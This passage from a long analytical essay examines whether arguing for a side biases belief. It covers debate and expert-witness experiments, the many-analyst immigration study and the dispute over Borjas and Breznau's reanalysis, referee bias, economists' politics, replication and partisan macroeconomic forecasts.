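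Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing activates motivated reasoning more than partisanship does, but their two experiments differed in more than the arguing. People in the first read only one argument, so they had less to filter. A drift of 2 points over three items is about 0.7 points per item, which could have gone undetected in the first experiment. Neither party had much at stake in the propositions, either, whereas Thaler found a partisan effect on questions where the answer reflects on a party's record.

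### A wish to win, or a one-sided search?

A person preparing a case looks mainly for points in its favour, and so finds more of them. She should allow for this one-sided search when deciding what to believe, just as a pollster who interviewed only churchgoers should not use their answers to judge how religious the country is. If she forgets, she becomes biased even without wanting the conclusion to be true.

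In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) tested whether wanting to persuade others adds to the effect of attending to one side's arguments. They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. According to Little and Nunnari, paying people to attend to one side's information had a similar effect to giving them a position to defend. Zhang and Rand published the work in 2025 under the title *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

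Zhang and Rand's finding means that a shift towards an assigned side is not, on its own, evidence of a directional motive. A think-tank analyst who spends a year collecting evidence for a tariff may come to overrate tariffs even if she took the job for the salary and has no wish to see them succeed. The people paid to persuade may still have deceived themselves, since similar effects can have different causes.

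The evolutionary theorists William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed the rival explanation that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. There is some evidence that conviction helps people persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele, writing for Imperfect Cognitions (2020), describe an experiment in which people grew more confident about their own test performance when they heard that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side got higher scores. But these results don't show that the bias exists because it helps people persuade, and one-sided preparation could have produced the same beliefs.

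In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded. Their theory predicts that people will be lazy and one-sided when producing reasons for their own opinions but demanding when they hear somebody else's. Big Think describes a test in which participants reviewed their answers to some problems alongside arguments from people who disagreed. One of those arguments was secretly the participant's own. Of the people who mistook their own bad argument for a stranger's, 69 percent rejected it and switched to the correct answer.

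If Mercier and Sperber are right, intellectuals' one-sidedness may do little harm as long as they have able opponents, since each side will find the faults the other missed. The tournaments offer little support for this. Debaters heard skilled speakers make the opposing case in debates of about an hour, yet they remained about as far apart as before. But the listeners might still have learned something, and speakers are less free to concede in a debate than in a seminar.

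The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023) that party loyalty gives people a motive to promote their party's interests, and that this unconsciously turns them into its "press secretaries". A press secretary starts with the need to defend the government and looks for whatever helps, instead of first asking whether the government was right. Williams accepts that much of the evidence for partisan bias also fits honest differences in information, trust and prior beliefs. His theory is mainly about the minority who follow politics closely, so it applies naturally to commentators.

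The theory would explain why arguing produced a bias in Little and Nunnari's second experiment. It fits the first experiment less well. Those participants were partisans, and when they already knew which side their party's politicians were on, they rated an argument for that side as more persuasive than one against it. But learning the party's side before the argument rather than after it did not change how they finally meant to vote or what they remembered, and strong partisans differed little from weak ones. Williams could reply that people do not start advocating for their party over an obscure voting reform when they have no audience to persuade. That is plausible, but the theory then needs to explain when loyalty turns into advocacy.

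### Experts hired by one side

Expert witnesses resemble intellectuals more than students do, because they have professional training and the courts want their honest judgement. In Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues' *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders from the same case files. The researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

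Only a deception of this kind could isolate the effect of being hired. In real cases, experts for the state report much higher psychopathy scores than experts for the defence. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. This selection alone could produce the difference in scores.

In the experiment, experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had hired them. The differences ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100. The corresponding figure for partisan bias in the public, from Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis, was 64. But the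 73 is based on the largest of several differences, and Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only in "some" experts.

The bias was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist than on the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University notes is more structured and leaves less to the assessor's judgement. Much intellectual work is closer to the checklist in how much it relies on judgement. Historians, for example, have no scoring manual for deciding how much weight to give one cause of a war.

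These experts were working within their own field, as were Kahan's judges, who had shown no clear political bias. The results may differ because judges have no client. Training could protect people from political bias but still leave them open to pressure from whoever is paying them. Alternatively, the experts may have known what an unbiased score would be and changed it to please the client. The debaters' bias was smaller, but it is better evidence about belief because they had a financial reason to report what they believed.

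### From an assignment to a career

All these experiments assigned people a side for minutes or hours, whereas an intellectual usually chooses her own and may hold it for forty years. Random assignment makes the experiments convincing, but it also removes that choice, which is the hardest feature of intellectual life to study.

The effect could be smaller when people choose which side to argue. Someone who already gives a view a 95 percent chance of being true has little room to become surer. If arguing multiplied her odds by 1.15, as it did for the debaters, she would end up at 95.6 percent. Her original choice explains nearly all of that belief, and the experiments don't show why she made it.

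Other features of an intellectual's career could make the effect larger. Intellectuals almost always know their side before they read the evidence, like the participants who showed the bigger shift. They also choose what to read, whereas Little and Nunnari gave both sides the same pool of information. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found that people who expected to persuade others of their own ability searched for information in a way that brought them more flattering feedback. Commentators can do the same when they choose which newspapers to read.

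Nobody knows whether the effects accumulate. The debating study followed people only until the next day, and debaters switch sides too often for any one position to become fixed. A survey of 109 evaluators of sexual offenders, which Palo Alto University summarised in *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, offers evidence closer to the effects of a career. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting that made the risk look as low as possible. Years of advocacy might have produced this preference, but lenient evaluators may also have attracted defence work from the start. The same difficulty arises in studying the press when editors hire columnists for their opinions.

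Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians, activists and other elites may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. They call this speculative, and their participants were online workers writing short arguments about measures they had mostly never thought about. Elites may also have stronger reasons to be accurate. Little and Nunnari suspect that letting people argue for the side they prefer would reveal a partisan bias that assigning sides at random conceals, but they have not tested this.

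If arguing for a side biases the person who argues, an intellectual's bias should follow the positions she has defended in public, even those unrelated to her party. For example, a left-wing economist who made her name attacking a left-wing theory would judge new evidence on it as unfairly as a conservative would. The parapsychologists and critics Koehler studied fit this description, since their dispute was not between political parties.

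## Do researchers' politics change what they find?

In the experiments described so far, people judged or argued from evidence that others had produced, but researchers also produce evidence themselves. They decide which years and countries to include, how to measure what they are studying and when to stop looking, so a wish for a particular answer could change a result before anyone reads it. A published paper usually reports the result of one set of choices, and readers can't see what other choices would have shown.

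In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as government provision of health care or housing. The purpose of this design, called a many-analyst study, was to find out how much their analyses would differ.

Each team began by reproducing a 2014 article by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no such effect in 17 European countries. The teams then received five waves of an international survey, covering 1985 to 2016, along with figures on immigration, and extended the analysis however they thought best. Two teams produced no comparable numbers. The other 71, with 158 researchers, ran 1,253 statistical models.

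The organisers expressed each result as the change in the probability that a person supports the programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were below −0.071 and a tenth were above 0.052. Breznau and colleagues reported that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs predicted hardly any of this spread. Even after coding every decision they could identify, they could not explain over 95 percent of the variance.

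The results also did not reflect the researchers' expectations. Before the analysis, about 55 percent of them thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes, and 37 percent thought it has no effect. The average estimate was 0.001. The researchers had first reproduced a null result, which may have pulled their estimates towards zero, but if they had mainly confirmed what they expected, the average should still have been more negative.

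Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses under one name, because they could choose from two measures of immigration and six kinds of social policy. If immigration increases support for public health care but reduces it for public housing, two teams can find opposite effects and both be right, and some of the spread in results would be real variation. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce the usual situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. Teams also disagree widely on questions that don't involve politics. Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, describe such disagreement among 70 teams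 analysing brain scans.

### Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis

Before they saw any data, the researchers had also said, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether immigration laws in their own country should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau later went back to these answers with George Borjas, a Harvard economist known for studies that find costs to immigration. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), they report that teams' estimates leaned towards the teams' own politics.

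They called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6. They called it anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2, unless most of the team was pro-immigration. The looser rule was necessary because only 7.7 percent of the researchers, about a dozen people, gave such an answer. These are the raw figures, with skill and peer ratings in standard deviations from the average:

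| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Mean estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| In the lowest tenth of estimates and significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| In the highest tenth of estimates and significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Statistical skill | −0.38 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Peer rating of the models | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

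The means are in the order one would expect from the teams' politics, but they are close together. The gap of 0.033 between the two outer groups is about a quarter of the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile of all estimates. Moderate teams produced most of the extreme results. Multiplying the percentages by the number of models gives about 79 extreme negative estimates, with 47 from moderate teams and 16 from each of the other two groups.

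The gap grows when Borjas and Breznau give every team equal weight and compare teams of similar size, skill, experience and academic discipline. Pro-immigration teams' estimates are then 0.085 higher on average than anti-immigration teams', with a standard error of 0.031. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the true gap could be trivial or very large.

The practical meaning of 0.085 is unclear. The published article treats the estimates as responses to a one-point rise in the immigrant share, which would imply that one extra immigrant per hundred people can shift public support by several percentage points. Borjas and Breznau's 2024 draft, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, interprets the same numbers as the effect of a ten-point rise. It is safer to compare the gap with the spread of the estimates, and by that measure the gap is large, at 68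 percent of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Yet the regressions that produce this gap explain only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the estimates, and that figure includes the contribution of discipline, skill, experience and team size, so politics alone must account for less. The gap is large but explains little because only nine teams are on one side of it and teams with the same politics disagreed a great deal among themselves. If two of these teams had published conflicting papers, politics would usually not have been the reason.

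Politics could still shift the average of a whole field, even if it explained little about any one paper. Suppose the moderate teams are unbiased and the adjusted figures are correct, so that the 31 pro-immigration teams come out 0.027 too high and the nine anti-immigration teams 0.057 too low. The average over all 71 teams is then off by

(31 × 0.027 − 9 × 0.057) / 71 = 0.005

This is about 4 percent of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The few dissenters cancel much of the majority's lean because they lean twice as strongly the other way. If every team had been pro-immigration, the error would have been 0.027, or 22 percent of that distance. On this question, even the most favourable reading of the evidence gives a small error for the field as it was and a moderate one for a field with no political variety.

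### How politics could get into a result

In 2022, Breznau and colleagues concluded that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance". They had estimated the effect of politics while holding constant the details of each team's model, such as its statistical method. Borjas and Breznau point out that this hides any effect politics has through a team's choice of model, because it compares only teams that made the same choice. This correction is sound whether or not the new estimates are right.

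Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to combinations of five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes into one score;
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every country in the survey;
- whether to include the 2016 wave.

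The teams used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau calculated an expected result for each combination by averaging all the estimates that used it. They then compared the expected results of the combinations that each kind of team chose. The gap was 0.058, or 68 percent of 0.085.

That percentage probably overstates the role of the five decisions. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, some combinations must have had very few users, and Borjas and Breznau note that only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results. When only one team uses a combination, its expected result is that team's own average, so the calculation uses the team's result to explain that same result. Borjas and Breznau also picked the five decisions out of 103 after seeing the data.

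Nobody recorded which models the teams tried and discarded, so the data can't show whether anyone searched for a result they wanted. Borjas and Breznau suggest that bias could arise fairly innocently, if a researcher stops searching once she has a result that makes a good story. The bias can be large even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose every reasonable model is equally likely to give a positive or a negative estimate, and a researcher will try up to three, stopping at the first positive estimate. All three will be negative one time in eight, so she will report a positive estimate 87.5 percent of the time. A colleague who stops at the first negative estimate will report a positive one only 12.5 percent of the time, though both will report models they can defend.

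Other participants rated the models from written descriptions, without knowing who had built them or what results they gave. They rated the moderate teams' models highest and the pro-immigration teams' lowest, although those teams scored best on statistical skill. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign that strong views lead to worse research. They concede that the raters may have preferred conventional designs close to the one everybody had just reproduced, and that an unusual design may be closer to the truth.

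Unlike most of the experiments in earlier sections, this one measured researchers' wishes and beliefs separately. Their views on immigration policy were almost unrelated to whether they thought immigration reduces support for social programmes (a correlation of −0.08). Controlling for that belief left the gap unchanged, and the belief did not significantly predict the estimates. If the gap is real, these results would point to a directional motive rather than an honest prior.

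But a supporter of immigration might want either answer. A reader of the Substack essay *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026) commented that many left-leaning academics would be pleased to learn that immigration raises support for the welfare state, whereas the commenter's libertarian friends like immigration partly because it might lower that support. Druckman and McGrath's test for a directional motive requires evidence that researchers aimed for a particular conclusion, and a question about border policy measures that aim only indirectly.

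### The dispute over disciplines

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they do not show a political bias. Auspurg and Brüderl object to how Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines, constructed the outcome and weighted the models.

The gap depends heavily on whether the analysis controls for discipline. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* report a gap of about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, when every team has equal weight and there are no controls. That gap could be due to chance. Controlling only for discipline raises it to 0.10. Statisticians call this suppression, where a relationship that is weak or absent in the simple comparison becomes clear only after an adjustment.

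Suppression can be real. Imagine ten pro-immigration teams, eight of sociologists and two of economists, and ten anti-immigration teams with the proportions reversed. Suppose economists' usual methods produce higher estimates, whatever their politics:

| | Sociologists | Economists | Average of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Anti-immigration | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.012 |

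In each discipline the political gap is 0.06, but the overall averages differ by only 0.006, because most of the anti-immigration teams belong to the discipline with higher estimates. Comparing teams within the same discipline would be correct here. Borjas and Breznau defend their controls this way, arguing that disciplines teach different methods and may also attract or produce people with different politics. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that suppression is rare and often means that the model is wrong, so anyone relying on it should explain why it occurs. Borjas and Breznau explain why discipline could distort the comparison, but not why it would hide a gap instead of exaggerating one.

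The other objection concerns four teams. Many teams mixed disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau built categories from the lead author's field and the mixture of fields in the team. Some categories contained only one team. In simplified form, their regression fits this equation:

team's average estimate = α × politics + effect of its category + other controls

Here α is the effect of politics that the regression estimates. When a category contains only one team, the regression can make the equation exact for that team at any value of α by adjusting the category's effect. The team's results therefore can't count for or against a political bias. Auspurg and Brüderl found that this left four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the claim of bias, with no influence on the result. When they recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect of politics was no longer statistically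 significant.

Auspurg and Brüderl called the original coding an error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that this is "simply false" and that the critics offer no new evidence requiring a correction. The dispute is partly about the word "error". The 80 estimates remain in the data file and in the stated total of 1,253, and the categories follow the rule that Borjas and Breznau describe, so nobody mistyped or deleted anything. In an earlier abstract of the comment, the data "were excluded"; in the later one they were "effectively excluded", which is more accurate. But a deliberate rule can still have a bad side effect, and removing four of the 71 teams matters when one of the groups being compared has only nine.

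Borjas and Breznau partly answer this in their supplement. When they used only the lead author's discipline, which gives fewer and larger categories, the gap fell to 0.068 (standard error 0.028) but remained significant. This version still used the outcome measure and weights that the critics also dispute. Another check used 28 categories, one for each combination of disciplines, and found a gap of 0.080. It is less reassuring because having more categories usually leaves more teams as the only one in their category.

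### How much of the finding survives?

Both sides ran many versions of the analysis and counted how many gave a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau found one in 88 percent of 883 models, while Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of 84. Both figures can be correct because each side chose which models to include. Borjas and Breznau combined the options in their own tables, whereas Auspurg and Brüderl changed the discipline codes, the outcome and the weights. All the models reuse the same 71 teams, so running hundreds of them shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices but adds no new evidence about researchers.

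The threshold for significance also affects the count. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) criticised Borjas and Breznau for marking results as significant when chance would produce them up to 10 percent of the time. The usual limit in many fields is 5 percent. Borjas and Breznau's reply to their critics included a table that raised the limit to 20 percent. Several of Gelman's readers pointed out that 10 percent is normal in economics, but none defended 20. The adjusted gap of 0.085 had a p-value of 0.008, so it is significant at all three limits.

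Gelman also thinks it is wrong to treat an effect as zero because it misses a significance threshold, which limits what can be concluded from the critics' 81 models. If the true gap were 0.05 and the standard error 0.03, an analysis would miss the 5 percent threshold about six times in ten. The unadjusted gap has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.11, which includes both zero and the published figure of 0.085. The data are too few to tell a large bias from none, so the Substack essay goes too far in saying that the study could be read as showing no detectable bias.

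The evidence therefore supports only a weak lean in the expected direction, of unknown size. Borjas and Breznau call it exploratory. They note that the original experiment was not designed to test for political bias, and that some researchers may have hidden anti-immigration views from the organisers. Neither side disputes the stronger result, that researchers with the same data and question got very different answers for reasons mostly unconnected with their politics.

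The argument has also become partly about the researchers themselves. A preprint version of the reply notes that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, and suggests that their work may itself be biased. This infers a motive from a pattern of conclusions, as Orwell did, and has the same weakness. People tend to re-examine studies they already doubt, so an unbiased critic could have a similar record. All four researchers had already written on immigration or attitudes to welfare, and Breznau had helped write the 2022 conclusion that he now rejects. He told PsyPost, in *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, that nearly all the models in their large check showed the correlation Borjas had first found.

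Outside experts might not settle the matter. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 researchers about a famous dispute in economics over a critic's reanalysis of a paper. The researchers reached no consensus, though they leaned slightly towards the critic.

### Do referees favour welcome results?

Before a journal publishes a study, other researchers review it, and their politics may affect which results are published. In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Abramowitz and two colleagues tested this with a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. As Borjas and Breznau describe the experiment, psychologists reviewed one of two otherwise identical versions. Half read that the activists had higher well-being than other students, and half read that the activists had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly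 higher when it reported that the activists had higher well-being.

In a similar experiment published in 2022, Henning Finseraas and two colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to review an invented study of relations between ethnic majorities and minorities. In one version, the conclusion was that contact between groups improves relations, which suits a left-liberal outlook. In the other, it supported a theory that stresses conflict. Reviewers who read the left-liberal conclusion thought the research design was better, although the design was the same in both versions. Finseraas and his colleagues found no such difference for a study on a topic without political stakes.

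Both experiments change the outcome of a study but keep its method the same, so, like the other experiments of this kind, they cannot separate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true from the effect of already thinking it likely. The Norwegian comparison shows that reviewers do not react to just any change of conclusion, but they may also have had stronger prior beliefs about ethnic relations than about the other topic.

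The cause matters less for the published record, however. Suppose researchers submit equal numbers of sound studies with welcome and unwelcome results, and referees accept 30 percent of the welcome ones and 20 percent of the unwelcome ones. Sixty percent of the published studies will then have welcome results. A reader who weighs every article fairly will be misled unless she knows that the acceptance rates differ and corrects for it. If most referees in a field have the same politics, this could keep an error going among careful scholars, and no test of how those scholars read evidence would detect the problem.

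If referees could not see a study's results, they could not favour it for reaching the conclusion they wanted or already expected. The referees in the many-analyst study rated teams without seeing their results. Nearly half of all participants in the study wanted much more relaxed immigration laws, yet the ratings did not favour pro-immigration teams. Some journals now offer a similar procedure, the registered report, in which they decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect the data.

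### Economists' politics and economists' results

Experiments on referees are small and artificial, so other researchers have looked for political differences in published work. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu used the campaign donations and petition signatures of some American economists to identify phrases in academic articles that go with left-wing or right-wing politics. They used those phrases to estimate the politics of economists who had never donated or signed a petition.

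Their estimates of politics were correlated with economists' numerical results, including results for quantities that several economists had tried to measure. One was the elasticity of taxable income, which describes how strongly people's reported income responds when they keep more of each extra dollar. Moving from the most left-wing author's estimate to the most right-wing author's lowered the best top tax rate from 84 to 58 percent. A standard formula for the top rate that raises the most revenue shows what this involves:

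top rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity, and a, which describes how income is spread among the rich, is about 1.5 in the United States. With that value, a rate of 84 percent corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.13, and 58 percent to about 0.48. Economists at the two political extremes therefore differ by a factor of almost four on how strongly high earners react to tax. Most economists are much closer together.

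We would see a correlation like this if politics biased research, but also if research changed politics. An economist who becomes convinced that high taxes do great damage has a good reason to donate to a party that promises to cut them. The researchers also found that economists with different politics tend to work in different fields, where they learn different methods. Borjas and Breznau's experiment at least partly avoids the reverse explanation, because its organisers asked about politics before the teams had any results. But many participants had studied immigration before, and their earlier findings may have shaped their politics.

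In *Who Said or What Said?*, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied whose name appeared on each. One statement, by John Maynard Keynes, criticised the use of mathematical formalism in economics. Agreement was 11.6 percent lower among participants who saw Keynes's name on it than among those who saw the name of Kenneth Arrow, a leading mathematical economist.

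Economists generally agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a source outside the mainstream than when it was attributed to a mainstream one. Yet 82 percent said that people should judge a statement only by its content. They also agreed less when no source was named, which suggests that part of the effect comes from deference to respected names rather than hostility to sources outside the mainstream. Some deference is reasonable. A criticism of mathematical methods is more informative when it comes from someone who has mastered them, just as testimony in court is more informative when it goes against the speaker's own interest.

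Javdani and Chang considered this explanation and rejected it. They argued that if economists were using the name as evidence, specialists in the topic would rely on it less than non-specialists, and people would feel less sure of their answers when it was missing, but neither happened. However, people are poor judges of their own confidence, and a specialist may know better than anyone how much weight a particular name deserves. Still, the size of the effect varied with the participants' own politics, which would not obviously follow from pure deference to authority. The experiment is fairly good evidence that economists are less neutral than they believe, but weaker evidence of partisan bias, because the division between mainstream and heterodox economics only partly matches the one between right and left.

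### Do politically slanted findings fail more often?

If politics leads researchers to accept weak results that suit them, those results should fail more often when other researchers repeat the studies. Psychology is a good field for testing this, since most academic psychologists in America are liberals and many of the field's studies have been repeated. Diego Reinero and colleagues ran such a test in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020). They took 194 articles whose findings researchers had tried to replicate, and asked doctoral students and members of the public from across the political spectrum to rate how liberal or conservative each abstract was.

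Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, regardless of who rated their political slant. There was modest evidence that findings with a strong slant in either direction replicated less often. The statistical strength of the original result predicted replication much more reliably than slant did.

This counts against the idea that liberal psychologists have filled their journals with false liberal findings, but a test of this size could easily miss a smaller effect. If we split the 194 articles into a more liberal and a more conservative half, and about half of each replicated, the difference between their replication rates would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Many of the findings also had little to do with politics, so the researchers had no partisan reason to want them.

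Replication also tests only some kinds of error. A loaded question can produce the same result each time it is asked, and a solid result can replicate even if researchers interpret it in a one-sided way. And no one can replicate a study that researchers avoided because they expected to dislike the result. A field could therefore have an excellent replication record and still leave out much of what matters on a political question.

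### Adversarial collaboration

Reinero's team included people who disagreed at the start about whether liberal bias had damaged psychology. They agreed on the method and registered their analysis before they saw the results. This is an adversarial collaboration, an arrangement that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted as an alternative to exchanges of comments and replies. It usually has three steps:

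1. The opponents write down what each of them predicts and which results would count against them.
2. They design a study together that both accept as fair, often with a neutral colleague to arbitrate.
3. They publish the results jointly, whatever these turn out to be, and may add separate comments on what they mean.

Kahneman used adversarial collaboration himself in a disagreement over whether money makes people happier. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth worked through the data together, with Barbara Mellers's help, and in 2023 reported that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. Each side's earlier analysis had missed part of the pattern. Rival papers might never have revealed this, because neither side would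 have had a reason to look for evidence that the other was partly right.

This arrangement limits how much researchers' wishes can affect a result. The opposing researchers fix the measures and the model before anyone knows which side each choice will help, and each has an incentive to notice choices that favour the other. Borjas, Breznau and their critics could agree in advance how to code disciplines, weight teams and define a meaningful gap, then repeat the experiment with new participants. They would need many more opponents of immigration. If there were 31 teams on each side instead of 31 and nine, and results varied as much between teams as before, the standard error would fall from 0.031 to about 0.021.

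A repeat could also help separate motive from honest differences of method. The organisers could give half the teams data with the immigration figures scrambled, so that those teams couldn't see which model gave which answer. Each team would commit to a model, which the organisers would then run on the real figures. If pro- and anti-immigration teams differed only when they could see their results, they must have been responding to the results. If they differed just as much when blind, the likelier cause would be training or theory, though an experienced researcher might guess the direction of a model's result.

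Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, two psychologists who study political bias, have argued that adversarial collaboration should become a normal part of social science, but the method has limits. Scholars have to volunteer, and those most attached to a position may be the least willing to have it tested. Two opponents can also share an assumption that neither questions. Opponents may also be hard to find in a field where only about one researcher in thirteen says they want tougher immigration laws.

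## Are partisan forecasters less accurate?

The dispute over the immigration study is hard to settle partly because nobody knows how much immigration affects support for social programmes. Forecasts, however, can eventually be checked against what happens. If Democratic and Republican forecasters predict different values for the same quantity, at least one group must be wrong on average, and their accuracy scores may show which.

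### Growth forecasts under Democratic and Republican presidents

The Wall Street Journal has surveyed professional economists about the American economy since the 1980s, and its survey, unlike most, names each forecaster. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used the names to look up the forecasters' politics in records of campaign donations, voter registration and partisan employment. Lakdawala writes that they identified the affiliations of 122 of the more than 300 economists.

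When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted GDP growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did, a gap equal to about 10 to 15 percent of average growth. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups' growth forecasts were nearly identical. Their forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates did not differ systematically under either party.

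An earlier version of the study, by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), covered 111 forecasters and gives the averages behind this result. The figures are for growth two quarters ahead, in percentage points:

| | Democratic president | Republican president |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast, Democratic forecasters | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| Average forecast, Republican forecasters | 2.64 | 3.11 |
| Average absolute error, Democratic forecasters | 1.42 | 2.80 |
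| Average absolute error, Republican forecasters | 1.50 | 3.16 |

Republican and Democratic forecasters both made errors about twice as large under Republican presidents. During those presidencies, the two groups' forecasts differed by 0.44 points, about a seventh of the Republicans' average error. A Republican who had copied the Democrats' forecasts would still have made large errors.

Republicans were less accurate than Democrats by 0.35 points under Republican presidents, but they were also slightly less accurate under Democratic ones. The difference between the two gaps is 0.27 points, with a standard error of 0.39, so it could easily be due to chance. Kay and colleagues get a more precise estimate by comparing forecasters in the same month and allowing for each person's usual accuracy. They find that having a Republican president added 0.165 points to Republicans' errors relative to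 Democrats' (standard error 0.073). This effect is statistically significant but is only about 5 percent of the Republicans' average error.

The accuracy result also depends on the luck of the economy. Every American recession between 1986 and 2023 began under a Republican president, and anyone who expects more growth than her colleagues will do worse than them in a recession, whatever her reasons. Suppose one forecast is always 0.44 points above another. If growth turns out lower than both, the higher forecast misses by 0.44 points more, and if growth turns out higher than both, it misses by 0.44 points less. Leaving aside the few outcomes that fall in between:

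difference in average error = 0.44 × (share of outcomes below both − share above both)

Under Republican presidents, the average Republican forecast missed by 3.16 points and the average Democratic forecast by 2.96. The formula gives this 0.20-point difference if growth came in below both forecasts about 73 percent of the time. With fewer recessions, the same optimism could have made the Republican forecasts more accurate than the Democratic ones. Orwell's correct prediction about Egypt is similarly weak evidence of good judgment, because his side happened to win.

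Kay and colleagues found that recessions do not explain why the forecasts differ. The gap stays at 0.41 points when they allow Democrats and Republicans to react differently to recessions, and between 0.37 and 0.50 when they leave out any one president. It is therefore fairly certain that the forecasts differ by party. It is much less certain which side was right, because the thousands of forecasts can be checked against the outcomes of only a few presidencies.

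### Noisy signals and political priors

To explain why the gap appears only for GDP, Kay and colleagues propose a model in which each forecaster combines a noisy signal about the economy with a prior that her politics has influenced. In the standard version of such a model, the forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal

w = noise variance / (noise variance + prior variance)

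A sensible forecaster puts more weight, w, on her prior when the signal is noisier. If a Republican and a Democrat see the same signal but have different priors, their forecasts will differ by w times the difference in their priors.

Suppose the two forecasters' priors are 1 point apart and each has a variance of 3. If the signal about growth has a noise variance of 2, the weight on the prior, w, is 2/5 and the forecasts differ by 0.4 points. If the signal about unemployment has a noise variance of 0.1, w is about 0.03 and the forecasts differ by about 0.03 points. The forecasters could therefore disagree as strongly about a president's effect on jobs as about his effect on growth and still make nearly the same unemployment forecast.

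If this is right, the gap should be wider for more distant forecasts, because forecasters have less reliable information about them. The 2023 figures support that only weakly. The gap was 0.33 points for growth one quarter ahead and 0.46 for two quarters ahead, but it did not widen further at three quarters or for the following year. Each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.1, so the pattern could be due to chance.

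The evidence against a partisan gap on other variables is also stronger for some than for others. For unemployment, the estimated difference is 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.1. For inflation, the estimate is 0.10 points in the expected partisan direction, with a margin of 0.23, so a gap of up to a third of a point remains possible. Kay and colleagues note that when inflation rose under Joe Biden, Republican forecasters predicted more of it than Democrats did. This fits the model, since inflation had become harder to predict, but it also fits a wish to see a Democratic president fail. However, inflation in 2021 and 2022 exceeded most forecasts, so the Republicans may have been closer to the truth.

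The forecasters in the model follow Bayes' rule without any motivated reasoning and differ only in their priors. But as Little showed, a prior that came from wishful thinking has the same effect as one that came from evidence, so the model cannot show how Republicans came to expect more growth.

### Do beliefs about tax cuts explain the optimism?

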